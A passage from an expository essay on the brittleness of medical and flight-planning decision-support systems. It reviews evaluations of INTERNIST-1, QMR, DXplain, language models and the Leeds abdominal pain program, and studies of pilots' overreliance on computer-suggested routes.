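INTERNIST-1 also could not withdraw a diagnosis when contradictory evidence came in. Because it stopped scoring the findings that the diagnosis had explained, an early mistake could keep evidence for the right disease from being counted. Pople described one way this could happen. The profile of portal hypertension (high pressure in the veins leading to the liver) lists both swollen veins in the gullet and vomiting of blood. The disease explains the vomited blood only if the patient has the swollen veins, but the program did not check this. Once it had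 concluded portal hypertension, it counted the blood as explained and did not look for another source of bleeding.

The program also dealt with one problem at a time. Pople described a patient with leptospirosis, an infection people can catch from animals. He thought most experienced physicians would consider the disease from the start, because the patient had an acute fever, liver and kidney trouble, and recent contact with small wild animals. INTERNIST-1 instead started with some of the findings and moved from one partial problem to the next. Pople wrote that it nearly always found a suitable way to frame a case eventually, and that a bad start rarely led to a false conclusion. But the program did not guarantee this and could not check whether it was working on the right problem.

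INTERNIST-1 did not represent time either. In one published session, the user entered 50 findings that the patient had and 15 that she did not, on two undated lists. Miller later illustrated the problem with two patients who have pain around the navel, pain in the lower right of the abdomen, and fever. In appendicitis, these develop within hours, in that order. In Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, the lower-right pain and fever may begin long before the pain around the navel. The two patients' entries would differ only in whether they describe the pain as acute or chronic.

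The program also counted related findings more than once, as MYCIN did. A patient with too much of one form of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the blood usually also has it in the urine. Each finding adds 10 points to the score for alcoholic hepatitis, although both come from the same disturbance. Miller and his co-authors wrote that this biased the program towards the most common explanation for a set of findings. Diseases that affect many organs had a similar advantage because their profiles were long, and Myers's team had to split some into parts. They separated the kidney form of lupus, for example, so that the program could compare it with other kidney diseases.

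### The 1982 evaluation

To find out how much these weaknesses mattered, Miller, Pople and Myers tested the program on case conferences from Massachusetts General Hospital, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. In these conferences, a physician called the discussant works through a difficult case in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then reveals what the patient had. The team chose cases from 1969 because they had not used any from that year to develop the program. They entered only the information the discussant had received and did not change the knowledge base during the trial.

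The 19 cases contained 43 major diagnoses. A diagnosis counted as correct if the program or physician stated it firmly or placed it first on a list of unresolved possibilities.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated firmly | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, first on an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong, stated firmly | 5 | 8 | 11 |
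| Wrong, first on an unresolved list | 6 | 5 | 2 |

INTERNIST-1 found 58% of the diagnoses, the hospital's clinicians 65% and the discussants 81%. The program named 11 diseases that the patients did not have, and the clinicians and the discussants each named 13. The numbers are small, so a difference of two or three diagnoses between the program and the clinicians means little, but the discussants' lead is more convincing.

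Firm diagnoses matter most for brittleness because the danger lies in confident errors. INTERNIST-1 made 22 firm diagnoses, of which 17 (77%) were right, compared with 74% for the clinicians and 73% for the discussants. Within its field, the program's firm diagnoses were about as reliable as the doctors', and it made fewer of them. Four of its five firm errors came in situations where the discussant was also wrong.

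Miller and colleagues sorted the program's errors into eight types and attributed four to the knowledge base and four to the program itself.

| Source of the error | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge base | Missing entries | A profile lacked a finding, or the vocabulary had no term for an important observation |
| Knowledge base | Incorrect entries | A rating was wrong |
| Knowledge base | No anatomy | The program could not relate a finding to the position of an organ |
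| Knowledge base | No severity | The program did not recognise how severe a finding or an organ's involvement was |
| Program | No sense of time | The order of events had no effect |
| Program | Scoring | The points put the wrong disease ahead |
| Program | No overview | The program could not consider several problems together |
| Program | Wrong attribution | A concluded disease took over a finding that it had not caused |

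Wrong attribution was the most frequent error, with six instances. In case 17-1969, the program had concluded hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease. The patient's blood was also low in potassium. Low potassium can help bring on encephalopathy, and the program's profile of the disease listed causes together with effects, so the program treated the low potassium as explained and did not look for its cause. In case 23-1969, INTERNIST-1 could not tell whether a swollen pancreas or a liver mass was pressing on the patient's stomach, and it diagnosed liver cancer in a patient with pancreatitis.

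These mistakes happened inside the program's field of competence, unlike the diagnosis of measles in a Chevrolet. The right disease was in the knowledge base, but the program chose another that shared many of its findings, as a doctor might. The patients were too complicated for the program's way of describing them.

The trial provides no evidence about how the program performs outside its field, because the team excluded cases with diagnoses missing from the knowledge base. Of the 42 cases they reviewed, 23 had at least one such major diagnosis. They considered these cases unfair because the program could not conclude a disease that it did not contain. They estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. If a typical case has three major diagnoses, the chance that the program covers all of them is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%, close to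 the 19 of 42 cases that remained. They added that the excluded diagnoses were no rarer or more complex than the others.

The exclusion makes sense for judging the scoring method, but it removes the uncertainty that matters most to a physician, who doesn't know beforehand whether the program covers a patient's disease. As a rough estimate, if the 23 excluded cases had as many major diagnoses on average as the others, they contained about 52. The program did not cover at least 23 of these, one per case. If it had found 58% of the other 29, it would have got 17 right, or about a third of the 52. Its score over all 42 cases would then have been about 44% instead of 58%.

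This is probably generous, because the findings of a missing disease count against the patient's other diseases and may be attributed to a wrong one. To tell whether performance declined gradually or abruptly, one would need to know how often INTERNIST-1 deferred in these cases and how often it firmly named a disease the patient did not have. The 23 cases would have made a good comparison with the 19, since they came from the same hospital, journal and year, but the team did not publish the program's answers to them. They concluded only that INTERNIST-1 was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

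### CADUCEUS and QMR

Pople planned a successor, CADUCEUS, to repair the program's reasoning. It would combine a network of causes with a classification in which a disease could belong to several categories at once. CADUCEUS could then establish something general, such as that the liver was involved, before it looked for the particular disease, and it could check whether a disease had caused a finding. Pople recognized that a program needs detailed knowledge of causes to test its explanations, but that when it has to work through all that detail, it may miss the single disease that would account for everything, much as the team's first program had done.

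CADUCEUS also required far more knowledge, which divided the team. Medical papers seldom described how a disease develops over time or how severe each sign becomes, and had no common format for it. According to Miller, Myers remarked that he had already put ten years into the knowledge base and did not have another hundred left for Pople's design. In the mid-1980s Pople continued with CADUCEUS, while Miller and Myers kept the old profiles and built a different program, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), around them.

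An INTERNIST-1 consultation took a physician 60 to 90 minutes and ended with the program's diagnoses, an approach Miller called the "Greek Oracle" model. He concluded that few doctors lose all their diagnostic ability when a case is difficult, and that a set of quick tools would serve them better. QMR, which ran on a personal computer, could show the most common findings of a disease within seconds, or list the diseases that resemble gout. Given fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red cell count, it ranked 135 possible diagnoses, with an infection of the heart's lining first.

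A physician could also propose a diagnosis, and QMR would list the findings that the diagnosis explained, the expected findings that the patient lacked, and the ones worth checking next. INTERNIST-1 computed how badly a disease fitted the patient but ignored the result if there was no competing disease. QMR showed much the same information to the physician, who could act on it. Neither program could suggest a disease missing from its knowledge base, but a physician who saw a poor fit in QMR had a reason to keep looking.

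The team also kept extending the knowledge base. They wrote a profile of Legionnaires' disease from individual case reports, and Myers reviewed it from scratch in 1980, after larger studies had appeared. Miller estimated that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1 to 3% a year. He thought the best treatments changed much faster, and that a program recommending them would need far more upkeep.

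Leaving the judgement to physicians works only if they understand what the program can do. When the team taught QMR at the annual meetings of the American College of Physicians, Miller found that doctors thought it had functions it lacked and overlooked some it had. An hour's lecture was not enough to correct this, and the doctors had to work through their own problems with an experienced user. A company began selling QMR in the early 1990s, and Miller suspected that sales eventually faltered because buyers got too little training. By 2010 it was no longer sold.

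### From four programs in 1994 to language models

By then QMR had several rivals, including DXplain, developed at Massachusetts General Hospital in the 1980s. In 1994 Eta Berner and colleagues published a comparison of QMR, DXplain, Iliad and Meditel in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) says DXplain was among the best of the four. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators*, a 2016 meta-analysis, pooled the available studies of each program. Meditel retrieved the right diagnosis in 81% of cases, DXplain in 68%, QMR in 64% and Iliad in 62%. This order means little because the results varied so much between studies; the confidence interval for Iliad runs from 38 to 86%.

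Feldman and colleagues later compared DXplain with language models, which generate text from patterns in their training data rather than from hand-written profiles. They gave 36 difficult cases to DXplain and to the early 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Gemini. As far as they could establish, the cases were unpublished, so the models were probably not trained on them. With laboratory results included, the right diagnosis was among the first 25 suggestions in 72% of cases for DXplain, 64% for ChatGPT and 58% for Gemini. Without them, the figures were 56%, 42% and 39%. None of the differences was statistically significant, and the study came from the laboratory that developed DXplain.

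All 36 diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, so this test, like the one in 1982, did not go outside the program's field of competence. DXplain missed nine of them. Some patients had a rare disease and mostly vague signs such as fever and anaemia, and the program ranked common diseases first. In a case of aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, the patient had had chest pain for three weeks, and DXplain's profile of the disease penalised such a long course too heavily. At least one of the language models listed the right disease in six of the nine cases. The instructions required at least 25 diagnoses for every case, so the study could not show whether the models would have reported that a case was beyond their competence.

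Newer models do considerably better on the kind of case conference that INTERNIST-1 faced. *An open access medical knowledge base for community driven diagnostic decision support* (2019) reports a test of DXplain on 24 cases from the same journal. DXplain put the right diagnosis first in 21% of them and among its top 20 in 58%. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model put it first in 60% of 377 recent conference cases and among its top ten in 84%, ahead of a group of 20 physicians. The two sets of cases differ, and a language model may have been trained on published cases. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark built on the same series, also notes that these conferences favour unusual and difficult patients and so do not measure performance in routine practice. Researchers at Mass General Brigham tested 21 general-purpose models on 29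 published cases, releasing the facts of each case in stages. According to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026), the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at listing the diseases that a patient might have. Physicians need that list early in a case, when there is still time to test for the alternatives.

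## Diagnostic programs moved to new hospitals

The tests of MYCIN, INTERNIST-1 and DXplain used patients whose diseases the programs covered. When a program moves to another hospital, the diseases may stay the same, but the patients, the doctors and the way doctors describe symptoms change. Researchers repeatedly measured the effect of such moves on a program for acute abdominal pain, which Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built at the University of Leeds around 1970. Although the program calculated probabilities from the records of earlier patients instead of using if-then rules, it is relevant to brittleness because other hospitals tried it on their own patients and published how often it was right.

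*Computer-Aided Medical Diagnosis* (Rogers, Ryack and Moeller, 1979) reviewed 58 diagnostic programs that researchers had tested on cases. Of these, 60% relied on Bayes' rule, as the Leeds program did. Different methods were about equally accurate on the same patients, but the accuracy of Bayes' rule ranged from 57% to 100% across different sets of patients. Rogers and colleagues thought the number and type of diseases probably explained most of that range.

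### How the Leeds program reached a diagnosis

A doctor examined the patient and filled in a form with about 36 items, such as the patient's age, where the pain began and whether the abdomen was rigid. The program chose among seven diagnoses. Six were diseases, including appendicitis, an inflamed gallbladder and a perforated ulcer. The seventh was "non-specific abdominal pain", meaning pain with no identifiable serious cause, which accounts for about half of such patients. For each diagnosis, the program stored counts from past records of how common it was and how often patients who had it showed each finding.

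Bayes' rule combines how common a disease is with how often a finding occurs in patients with and without it. Suppose that 25% of patients have appendicitis, and that a certain finding is present in 60% of them but in only 10% of everyone else. The finding is then six times as common in patients with appendicitis as in those without it. Before the examination, the odds of appendicitis are 1 to 3. If the patient has the finding, the odds are multiplied by six and become 6 to 3, a probability of 67%.

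The program repeated this multiplication for every item on the form, as if the findings were independent. A second finding that was also six times as likely in appendicitis would raise the odds to 36 to 3, a probability of 92%. If the second finding only duplicated the first, the correct probability would still be 67%. MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 overcounted related evidence in a similar way.

### The 1972 trial at home

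The team's main trial, published in 1972, covered 304 patients who came to one surgical unit at the General Infirmary in Leeds during 11 months of 1971. The researchers entered what the registrar, a surgeon in training, had recorded on first seeing each patient, and they did not show the doctors in charge the program's answer.

The program's leading diagnosis was right in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The registrars were right in 77.0% of cases using the same observations. The most senior doctor to see each patient, often some hours later when the signs were clearer, was right in 79.6%. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis.

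Eight patients had conditions that were not on the program's list, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst. Two others could not be scored because the doctors did not agree on what to enter. The team counted all ten as errors. Without them, accuracy would have been 94.9%, but de Dombal and his colleagues called that unrealistic, since a hospital can never be sure that its next patient has a disease on the list. Ten years later, INTERNIST-1's team left such patients out.

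In this trial the program had every advantage of being at home. Its counts came from Leeds, and its own designers ran the test.

### What a move does to the arithmetic

The table follows the same finding through 1,000 patients at each of three imaginary hospitals. The program keeps the counts it brought from home.

| Hospital | Appendicitis, finding recorded | No appendicitis, finding recorded | True chance of appendicitis when the finding is recorded | Program's figure |
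|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home: 250 of 1,000 have appendicitis | 150 | 75 | 67% | 67% |
| New hospital: 100 of 1,000 have appendicitis | 60 | 90 | 40% | 67% |
| New hospital, where staff also record the finding twice as often in other patients | 60 | 180 | 25% | 67% |

In the second hospital, patients with appendicitis have the same symptoms as in the original hospital, but they make up a smaller share of all patients. An emergency department that sees everyone with a stomach ache will have a smaller share of appendicitis cases than a surgical ward that receives only the patients a family doctor was worried about. In the third hospital, the staff also use a word more loosely, perhaps writing "rigid" where a Leeds surgeon would have written "tender". The program displays 67% in all three hospitals, and the doctor sees nothing to suggest that the figure is no longer accurate in the second and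 third.

The program makes a different error when a patient's disease is not on its list of seven diagnoses. It divides all the probability among those seven, so it has to assign one of them to a patient with an ovarian cyst.

Hasman's *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* describes three problems that arose in practice. Referral policies differed between hospitals, which changed how common each disease was among their patients. Doctors in different places interpreted the same terms differently, which Hasman thought could make the program dangerous. And because the program's list of diagnoses was short, a doctor had to judge whether each patient was suitable for it.

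### The British trial of 1986

Doctors in Copenhagen were using the program on their own patients by 1976, and a later European project involved 19 countries. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, 1986) describes the largest published test, which took place in eight British hospitals. The test followed 16,737 patients, 4,075 before the computers arrived and 12,662 afterwards. By then the program used counts from 6,000 patients in 13 countries.

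The first doctor to see each patient, usually a junior, diagnosed 45.6% of cases correctly before and 65.3% afterwards. Operations that found nothing needing surgery fell from 313 a year to 174. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The program's own accuracy was lower than expected from the Leeds trial. Its leading diagnosis was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%. Doctors had not entered patients whose diagnosis they thought obvious, and adding those brought the figure to just over 70%, still more than 20 points below the 1972 result.

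In four of the hospitals, Adams and colleagues divided 112 doctors into groups to measure how much of the doctors' improvement came from the computer. Doctors who used only structured forms, which made them ask and write down the same things every time, improved from 45.7% to 56.7%. Those who had forms and a computer reached 64.8%. When doctors also received regular feedback on their own results, every hospital averaged at least 68%. The forms, which need no computer, therefore account for 11 of the 19 points gained by the doctors who had forms and a computer.

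In earlier work at Leeds, *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues, 1975) reported that the accuracy of unaided clinicians rose from 73% to 84% during the first five months with the system and fell again when the feedback stopped. A hospital could therefore benefit from importing the program even if the program worked badly there. Sutton's hostile review, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), drew that conclusion. It described the system as lacking "common sense" and as less accurate than clinicians, and recommended that future work concentrate on the forms and the feedback.

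At the three hospitals where the computer stood in the emergency department, 5,825 of the 9,150 patients seen during the test period had non-specific pain. Someone who gave every patient that diagnosis would have been right 64% of the time, but would have sent every case of appendicitis home. The program's 68.2% accuracy was clearly only a little better, although the two figures do not describe exactly the same patients. Among the 1971 Leeds patients, the same strategy would have been right 49% of the time, and the program beat it by 43 percentage points.

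### Tests by other people

The program's record on appendicitis alone is more informative than its overall accuracy. *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) collected studies with enough data to calculate the percentage of patients with appendicitis whom the program identified and the percentage of patients without it whom the program correctly cleared. The table gives six of the review's results for the Leeds program, with the unaided doctors' results where a study had them.

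| Test | Patients with appendicitis | Program: identified / cleared | Unaided doctors: identified / cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972, Leeds, by the program's developers | 28% | 99% / 96% | 87% / 85% |
| 1976, another centre, by the developers | 33% | 91% / 99% | – |
| 1980, another centre, by the developers | 33% | 81% / 78% | – |
| 1987, another centre, independent | 23% | 72% / 53% | 78% / 39% |
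| 1992, another centre, independent | 6% | 63% / 95% | 79% / 92% |
| 1993, another centre, independent | 17% | 53% / 90% | – |

The 1987 test had only 77 patients, 18 of them with appendicitis, so its percentages are rough. The 1992 test is much more precise because it had almost 2,000 patients. In that test, the program missed more than a third of the appendicitis cases, and the doctors missed about a fifth.

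Liu and colleagues also analysed 30 studies of abdominal pain tools, most not from Leeds. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool diagnoses appendicitis in a patient who has it, divided by the odds that it does so in a patient who does not. A useless tool scores 1. The ratio was about eight times as high when researchers tested a tool at the centre that had developed it as when they tested it on new patients elsewhere.

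Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a related Bayesian program, CAD-A, on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program's accuracy ranged from 48% to 59% across the hospitals, while the clinicians were right in 65% of cases at all three. The clinicians' steady accuracy suggests that the program's results did not vary simply because some hospitals had harder cases. Sutton concluded that such programs had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

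Hasman wrote that many hospitals in the European project and in worldwide studies reproduced the gains of the British trial. But doctors achieved those gains using the whole package, not the program alone. In a trial that randomly assigned doctors to four groups and covered 5,193 patients, doctors given forms, with or without the program's output, admitted fewer patients to hospital (34 to 39%, against 43%). According to Liu and colleagues, the trial showed no difference between the groups in burst appendixes or needless operations.

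### Which cause did the damage

A change in how common appendicitis is cannot explain the fall in the program's detection of it, from 99% to 63% or less. If patients with appendicitis look the same as before and the staff describe them the same way, a program with fixed counts will recognise the same proportion of them, whether they make up 28% of all patients or 6%. Its probabilities will become inaccurate, as in the second hospital of the worked example. For detection to fall, the patients with appendicitis must look different, perhaps because they arrive earlier in the illness, or the staff must record them differently. A program's accuracy at its original hospital can also be misleadingly high, because its counts reflect the peculiarities of the records its designers collected.

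A tool's accuracy also depends on what the patients without the disease are like. The Alvarado score, an eight-item checklist that a doctor adds up on paper, was developed from hospital patients in Philadelphia, 82% of whom had appendicitis. It correctly ruled out the disease in only 26 of the 50 who did not have it, presumably because anyone admitted to that group already looked like a case of appendicitis. The score did better in an independent test published in 2000, where 35% of the patients had appendicitis. It correctly ruled out the disease in 70 of 80 patients and identified it in 45 of 48. Across all the tools, though, Liu and colleagues found no relation between accuracy and how common appendicitis was.

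Liu and colleagues could not separate the remaining causes because they had too few studies to examine more than one factor at a time. Developers tended to run the early tests at their own hospitals, while outsiders tended to run the later ones elsewhere. Developers who tested their own tools got odds ratios about three times as high as independent evaluators did. The ratio also fell by about 12% with each year of publication, or nearly sevenfold over 15 years, almost as much as the eightfold difference associated with the move. Part of that difference may therefore be due to who ran the test. Unaided doctors' results did not vary in this way, which makes it less likely that the later patients were simply harder to diagnose, but only nine studies reported those results.

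The review included no rule-based expert systems, although the reviewers had set up a category for them, so it offers no direct comparison with programs like MYCIN. The nearest substitute is a 1972 test at Leeds. *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using “Estimates” Provided by Clinicians* (Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues) describes running the program on 472 patients twice, once with counts from 600 real cases and once with figures that six clinicians had estimated. Rogers and colleagues give the accuracy as 91.1% with the counts and 82.2% with the estimates. A rule's certainty factor is also a specialist's estimate, and using estimates lowered accuracy by about nine points even before the program moved to another hospital. Certainty factors are also fixed in advance, so a rule-based program would be exposed to the same error as the Leeds program if its users applied a word more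 loosely than its developers did.

### A cliff or a slope

The Leeds program's performance seems to have declined by degrees when it moved to other hospitals. At home it was well ahead of the surgeons. Elsewhere it was roughly level with them or somewhat behind, by an amount that varied from place to place. Even the poor result of 1987 came from a hospital where the doctors also did badly, correctly ruling out appendicitis in only 39% of the patients who did not have it. In 1992 the program's odds ratio was about 31 and the doctors' about 44. The program's ratio was much higher in 1972, at about 1,900, but that figure depends heavily on the single case it missed that year, and a ratio of 31 is still far from useless.

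These results don't properly test whether performance declines gradually as hospitals differ more from Leeds, because nobody ranked the hospitals by that difference. The table of appendicitis results is in date order, so readers could mistake its steady decline for an effect of increasing difference from Leeds. All the hospitals were also treating the complaint the program was built for, so the results cover only the program's field of competence and the area near its edge. Performance could still drop sharply beyond that.

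At Leeds the program gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 85%. Adams and colleagues did not report the probabilities it gave its wrong answers in the eight British hospitals, and Liu and colleagues complained that most studies were unclear about what happened when a tool gave no definite answer. The program's probabilities probably stayed high as its accuracy gradually fell, since nothing in the calculation responds to a change of hospital.

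### Refitting and retraining

The obvious remedy is to replace the imported counts with local ones. In the worked example, a hospital that corrected only the share of appendicitis, from 25% to 10%, would lower the program's figure from 67% to 40%. That is right for the second hospital but still much too high for the third, which must also recount how often its staff record the finding. With both corrections the program gives 25% there, which is accurate but less useful, because a finding that doctors record loosely is weaker evidence about the patient. Refitting can correct the program's probabilities, but it cannot restore information that the staff never recorded.

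Local counts take a long time to collect. Only 7 of the 304 Leeds patients had a perforated ulcer, so at that rate a unit would need more than six years to see 50 such patients. Pooling patients from many hospitals, as the British trial did, is faster, but a pooled average may not fit any particular hospital. Adams and colleagues did not compare the pooled counts with each hospital's own, so their trial cannot show how much refitting would have helped. In Scotland, Sutton's amended version of CAD-A was 56 to 62% accurate, which was better than the original but below the clinicians' 65%.

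De Dombal's team put much of its effort into getting doctors to record findings consistently. Before choosing the items for the form, they checked whether different doctors recorded each one the same way. They dropped the items that doctors interpreted too differently and defined the rest precisely. New users learned these definitions in training. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, staff who had never used the system needed about two months before its diagnoses became more accurate than those of unaided clinicians.

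New counts and training don't help a patient whose disease is missing from the list. The team added gynaecological disorders and other conditions to the list, but Hasman reported that performance fell, and de Dombal concluded that each system should deal with a single clinical problem where possible. The doctor must then decide which patients have that problem. When the Leeds program moved to the emergency department of its own hospital, Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) had to exclude 341 of 1,537 patients because their pain had lasted longer than a week, came from another identifiable condition, or had already gone.

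## People who relied on a system past its limits

The Leeds program depended on a doctor to decide which patients suited it, and many expert systems relied on their users in the same way. McCarthy wrote that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided that its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. Researchers who study decision aids call this keeping a person in the loop, and *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) describes it as a safety valve against brittleness. This safeguard works only if the user notices that something is wrong.

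In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) watched technicians repair equipment with an expert system. When events departed from what the system's designers had foreseen, some technicians recovered and others did not. An invented example shows what recovery takes. Suppose a program asks for a voltage in a circuit, and the technician's test lead is broken, so the meter reads zero. The program's rules treat zero as a sign of a dead power supply, so once the technician enters the reading, it recommends a new one. A technician who has noticed that the machine's lamps are still lit will doubt the reading and check the lead. Another, who entered the same zero but sees the job as supplying the numbers the program asks for, will replace a working part.

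### Thirty pilots and a flight planner

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) gave similar groups of airline pilots different versions of a planning tool to find out whether its design affected how well they caught its mistakes. A flight rarely follows its original plan exactly. When a storm develops ahead, the crew has to find a new route, weighing safety, fuel, time and passenger comfort.

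The Flight-Planning Test Bed showed the aircraft and its possible routes on a map, with the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. It searched for routes instead of applying a specialist's rules, so it was not an expert system like MYCIN, but it was brittle in much the same way. It treated forecasts as fact, so a route that passed just outside a forecast storm counted as clear, however likely the storm was to grow or move.

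Layton and colleagues compared three versions of a flight-planning tool. In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points in turn, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes. In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation, and the computer returned the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both functions and also displayed its own route, with the limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, as soon as it detected a problem with the original plan.

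The 30 pilots were all male volunteers from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version. Each session lasted about three hours, and the first half was training. Each pilot then worked through the same four cases in the same order while thinking aloud. The table shows how many pilots chose the route the computer favoured, or the direction it favoured in Cases 2 and 4.

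| Case | Quality of the computer's choice | Sketching (of 10) | Request (of 10) | Automatic (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to the Chicago area | Reasonable, but close to a storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2. Oakland to the Chicago area | Better than the alternative | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | A matter of judgement | 5 | 5 | 7 |

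In Case 1 every pilot went north of the storm, but most of those who sketched their own route stayed farther from it. To decide where to go from a particular navigation point, they enlarged the map around it and saw how close the direct path came to the forecast storm. Several wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved. Of the 20 pilots who used the other two versions, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national map and accepted it. That route was acceptable, so nobody made a mistake, but the suggestion had clearly changed what the pilots examined.

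The tool helped in Case 2. Four of the ten sketching pilots flew south of the storm into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketching pilots never opened the wind map. The computer allowed for the wind, and almost everyone who could get a route from it went north.

### The poor route to San Antonio

The researchers built Case 3 from real weather data and chose it because the computer's suggestion was poor. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. When set to allow no turbulence or precipitation, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two might have merged. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and precipitation, the computer proposed a western route, which the researchers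 considered clearly better.

One pilot in the sketching group, three in the request group and four in the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith, McCoy and colleagues wrote in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a NASA report on the same experiment, that one design led "four times as many pilots" to accept a poor plan, but that ratio compares four people with one. If five of the 20 pilots in the sketching and automatic groups were going to choose the eastern route whichever version they had, at least four of them would be in the automatic group by chance about 15% of the time. Combining the two versions that could propose routes gives 7 of 20 pilots, against 1 of 10 in the sketching group, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about as often. Layton and colleagues did not report a significance test for this comparison. In Case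 1, 18 of the 20 pilots whose version could propose routes took the computer's route, and only 2 of the 10 sketching pilots did, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that a suggestion influences people's choices and weaker evidence that it leads them to bad ones.

Pilots accepted the poor route even after considering others. Nine of the ten in the automatic group worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group. One pilot sketched a western route, saw that moderate turbulence was forecast along its last third, and went back to the computer's eastern route. He later told the researchers that he preferred the western one.

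A pilot with the request version ran into the same turbulence. The computer had also given him the eastern route first. He sketched a western route, raised the altitude of the turbulent leg, compared the result with the eastern route, and then tried another way west. In the end he took his first western route, expecting to change it if the weather developed differently. He had tried to fix the turbulent leg, whereas the pilot with the automatic version dropped the whole route because of the turbulence.

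Layton and colleagues thought the second pattern, which psychologists call elimination by aspects, explained several of the bad choices. A person discards an option because it fails on one criterion, without comparing its overall merits with those of the others. If the computer has already put a route on the screen, that route is what remains after the pilot discards his own. The pilots who accepted the computer's route also did not seem to consider that the storms beside it might move. The researchers called "overreliance" too shallow a label because it does not help a designer identify which part of the pilot's reasoning went wrong or which feature of the display caused it.

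Having pilots sketch their own routes reduced one kind of mistake, but others remained. The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route did so without any suggestion. He picked each leg by which next point was farther from the nearest storm, and never compared the two routes as a whole. He was also looking at the forecast while he planned the first part of the flight, apparently without realising it, and the storms that put him off going west were not on the current map. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. Another sketching pilot flew east around the entire storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

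### Did the pilots meet McCarthy's condition?

These pilots had the common sense a designer would hope for in a user. They knew how thunderstorms behave, and several showed it in Case 1. The researchers found no apparent relationship between a pilot's performance and his experience with flying or computers. Good judgement in the user was therefore not enough to prevent errors, at least on this task. A few of the pilots seem to have known enough to correct the tool but not to have applied that knowledge when it mattered.

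The other half of McCarthy's condition, that the user understands the program's limitations, is harder to assess. Layton and colleagues describe training the pilots to use the system but do not mention telling them that it planned routes as if the forecasts were correct. A pilot who knew this might have examined the two storms more carefully. The computer's routes in the first two cases were sound, which may have led the pilots to trust it in Case 3. Since everyone saw the cases in the same order, the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of the suggestion itself.

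The experiment also left out much of what happens on a real flight. No aircraft was in danger, no dispatcher or air traffic controller objected to a route, and the pilots had learned the tool about 90 minutes earlier. The researchers chose one case in four to expose the tool's flaw, so the experiment cannot show whether the tool would do more good than harm in service, which depends partly on how often such cases come up. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, who cite the work as a warning to anyone adopting such tools, note that the planner improved its users' average performance but made some of them worse where it was brittle.

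Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describe an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on results from both the pilots and the dispatchers, and stressed the effect of a recommendation that appears while the user is still working out the problem. The pilots' results in Case 3 provide little evidence about timing, because only one more pilot chose the poor route when the computer suggested it unprompted than when pilots had to ask for a route.

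### Programs that comment on the user's work

MYCIN collected the facts and recommended a treatment, which the physician could accept or reject. With a critiquing program, or critic, the user works on the problem first and the program comments on the result. QMR did something similar when it listed the findings that a physician's own diagnosis failed to explain. A technical report from DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, recommends critics for open-ended fields where nobody can write down all the relevant knowledge, because a critic can operate with limited knowledge. It also recommends them where users are unwilling to hand over the decision.

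Blood banks provided a test of this kind of reliance. Before a transfusion, a laboratory checks whether the patient has antibodies that would attack the donor's red cells. A technologist mixes the patient's serum with several samples of red cells whose surface markers, or antigens, are known, and sees which react. In a simplified example, sample 1 carries the antigens D and K, sample 2 carries K and E, and sample 3 carries D and E. Samples 1 and 3 react, but sample 2 does not. An antibody against K or E should have reacted with sample 2, so the technologist rules both out, leaving the antibody against D.

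A critiquing program can check this work without solving the case. If the technologist rules out the antibody against D by mistake, the program needs only one rule to object, because every sample that carries D reacted and so nothing justifies ruling the antibody out. She sees the objection while she is still looking at the samples, so she can check whether it is right.

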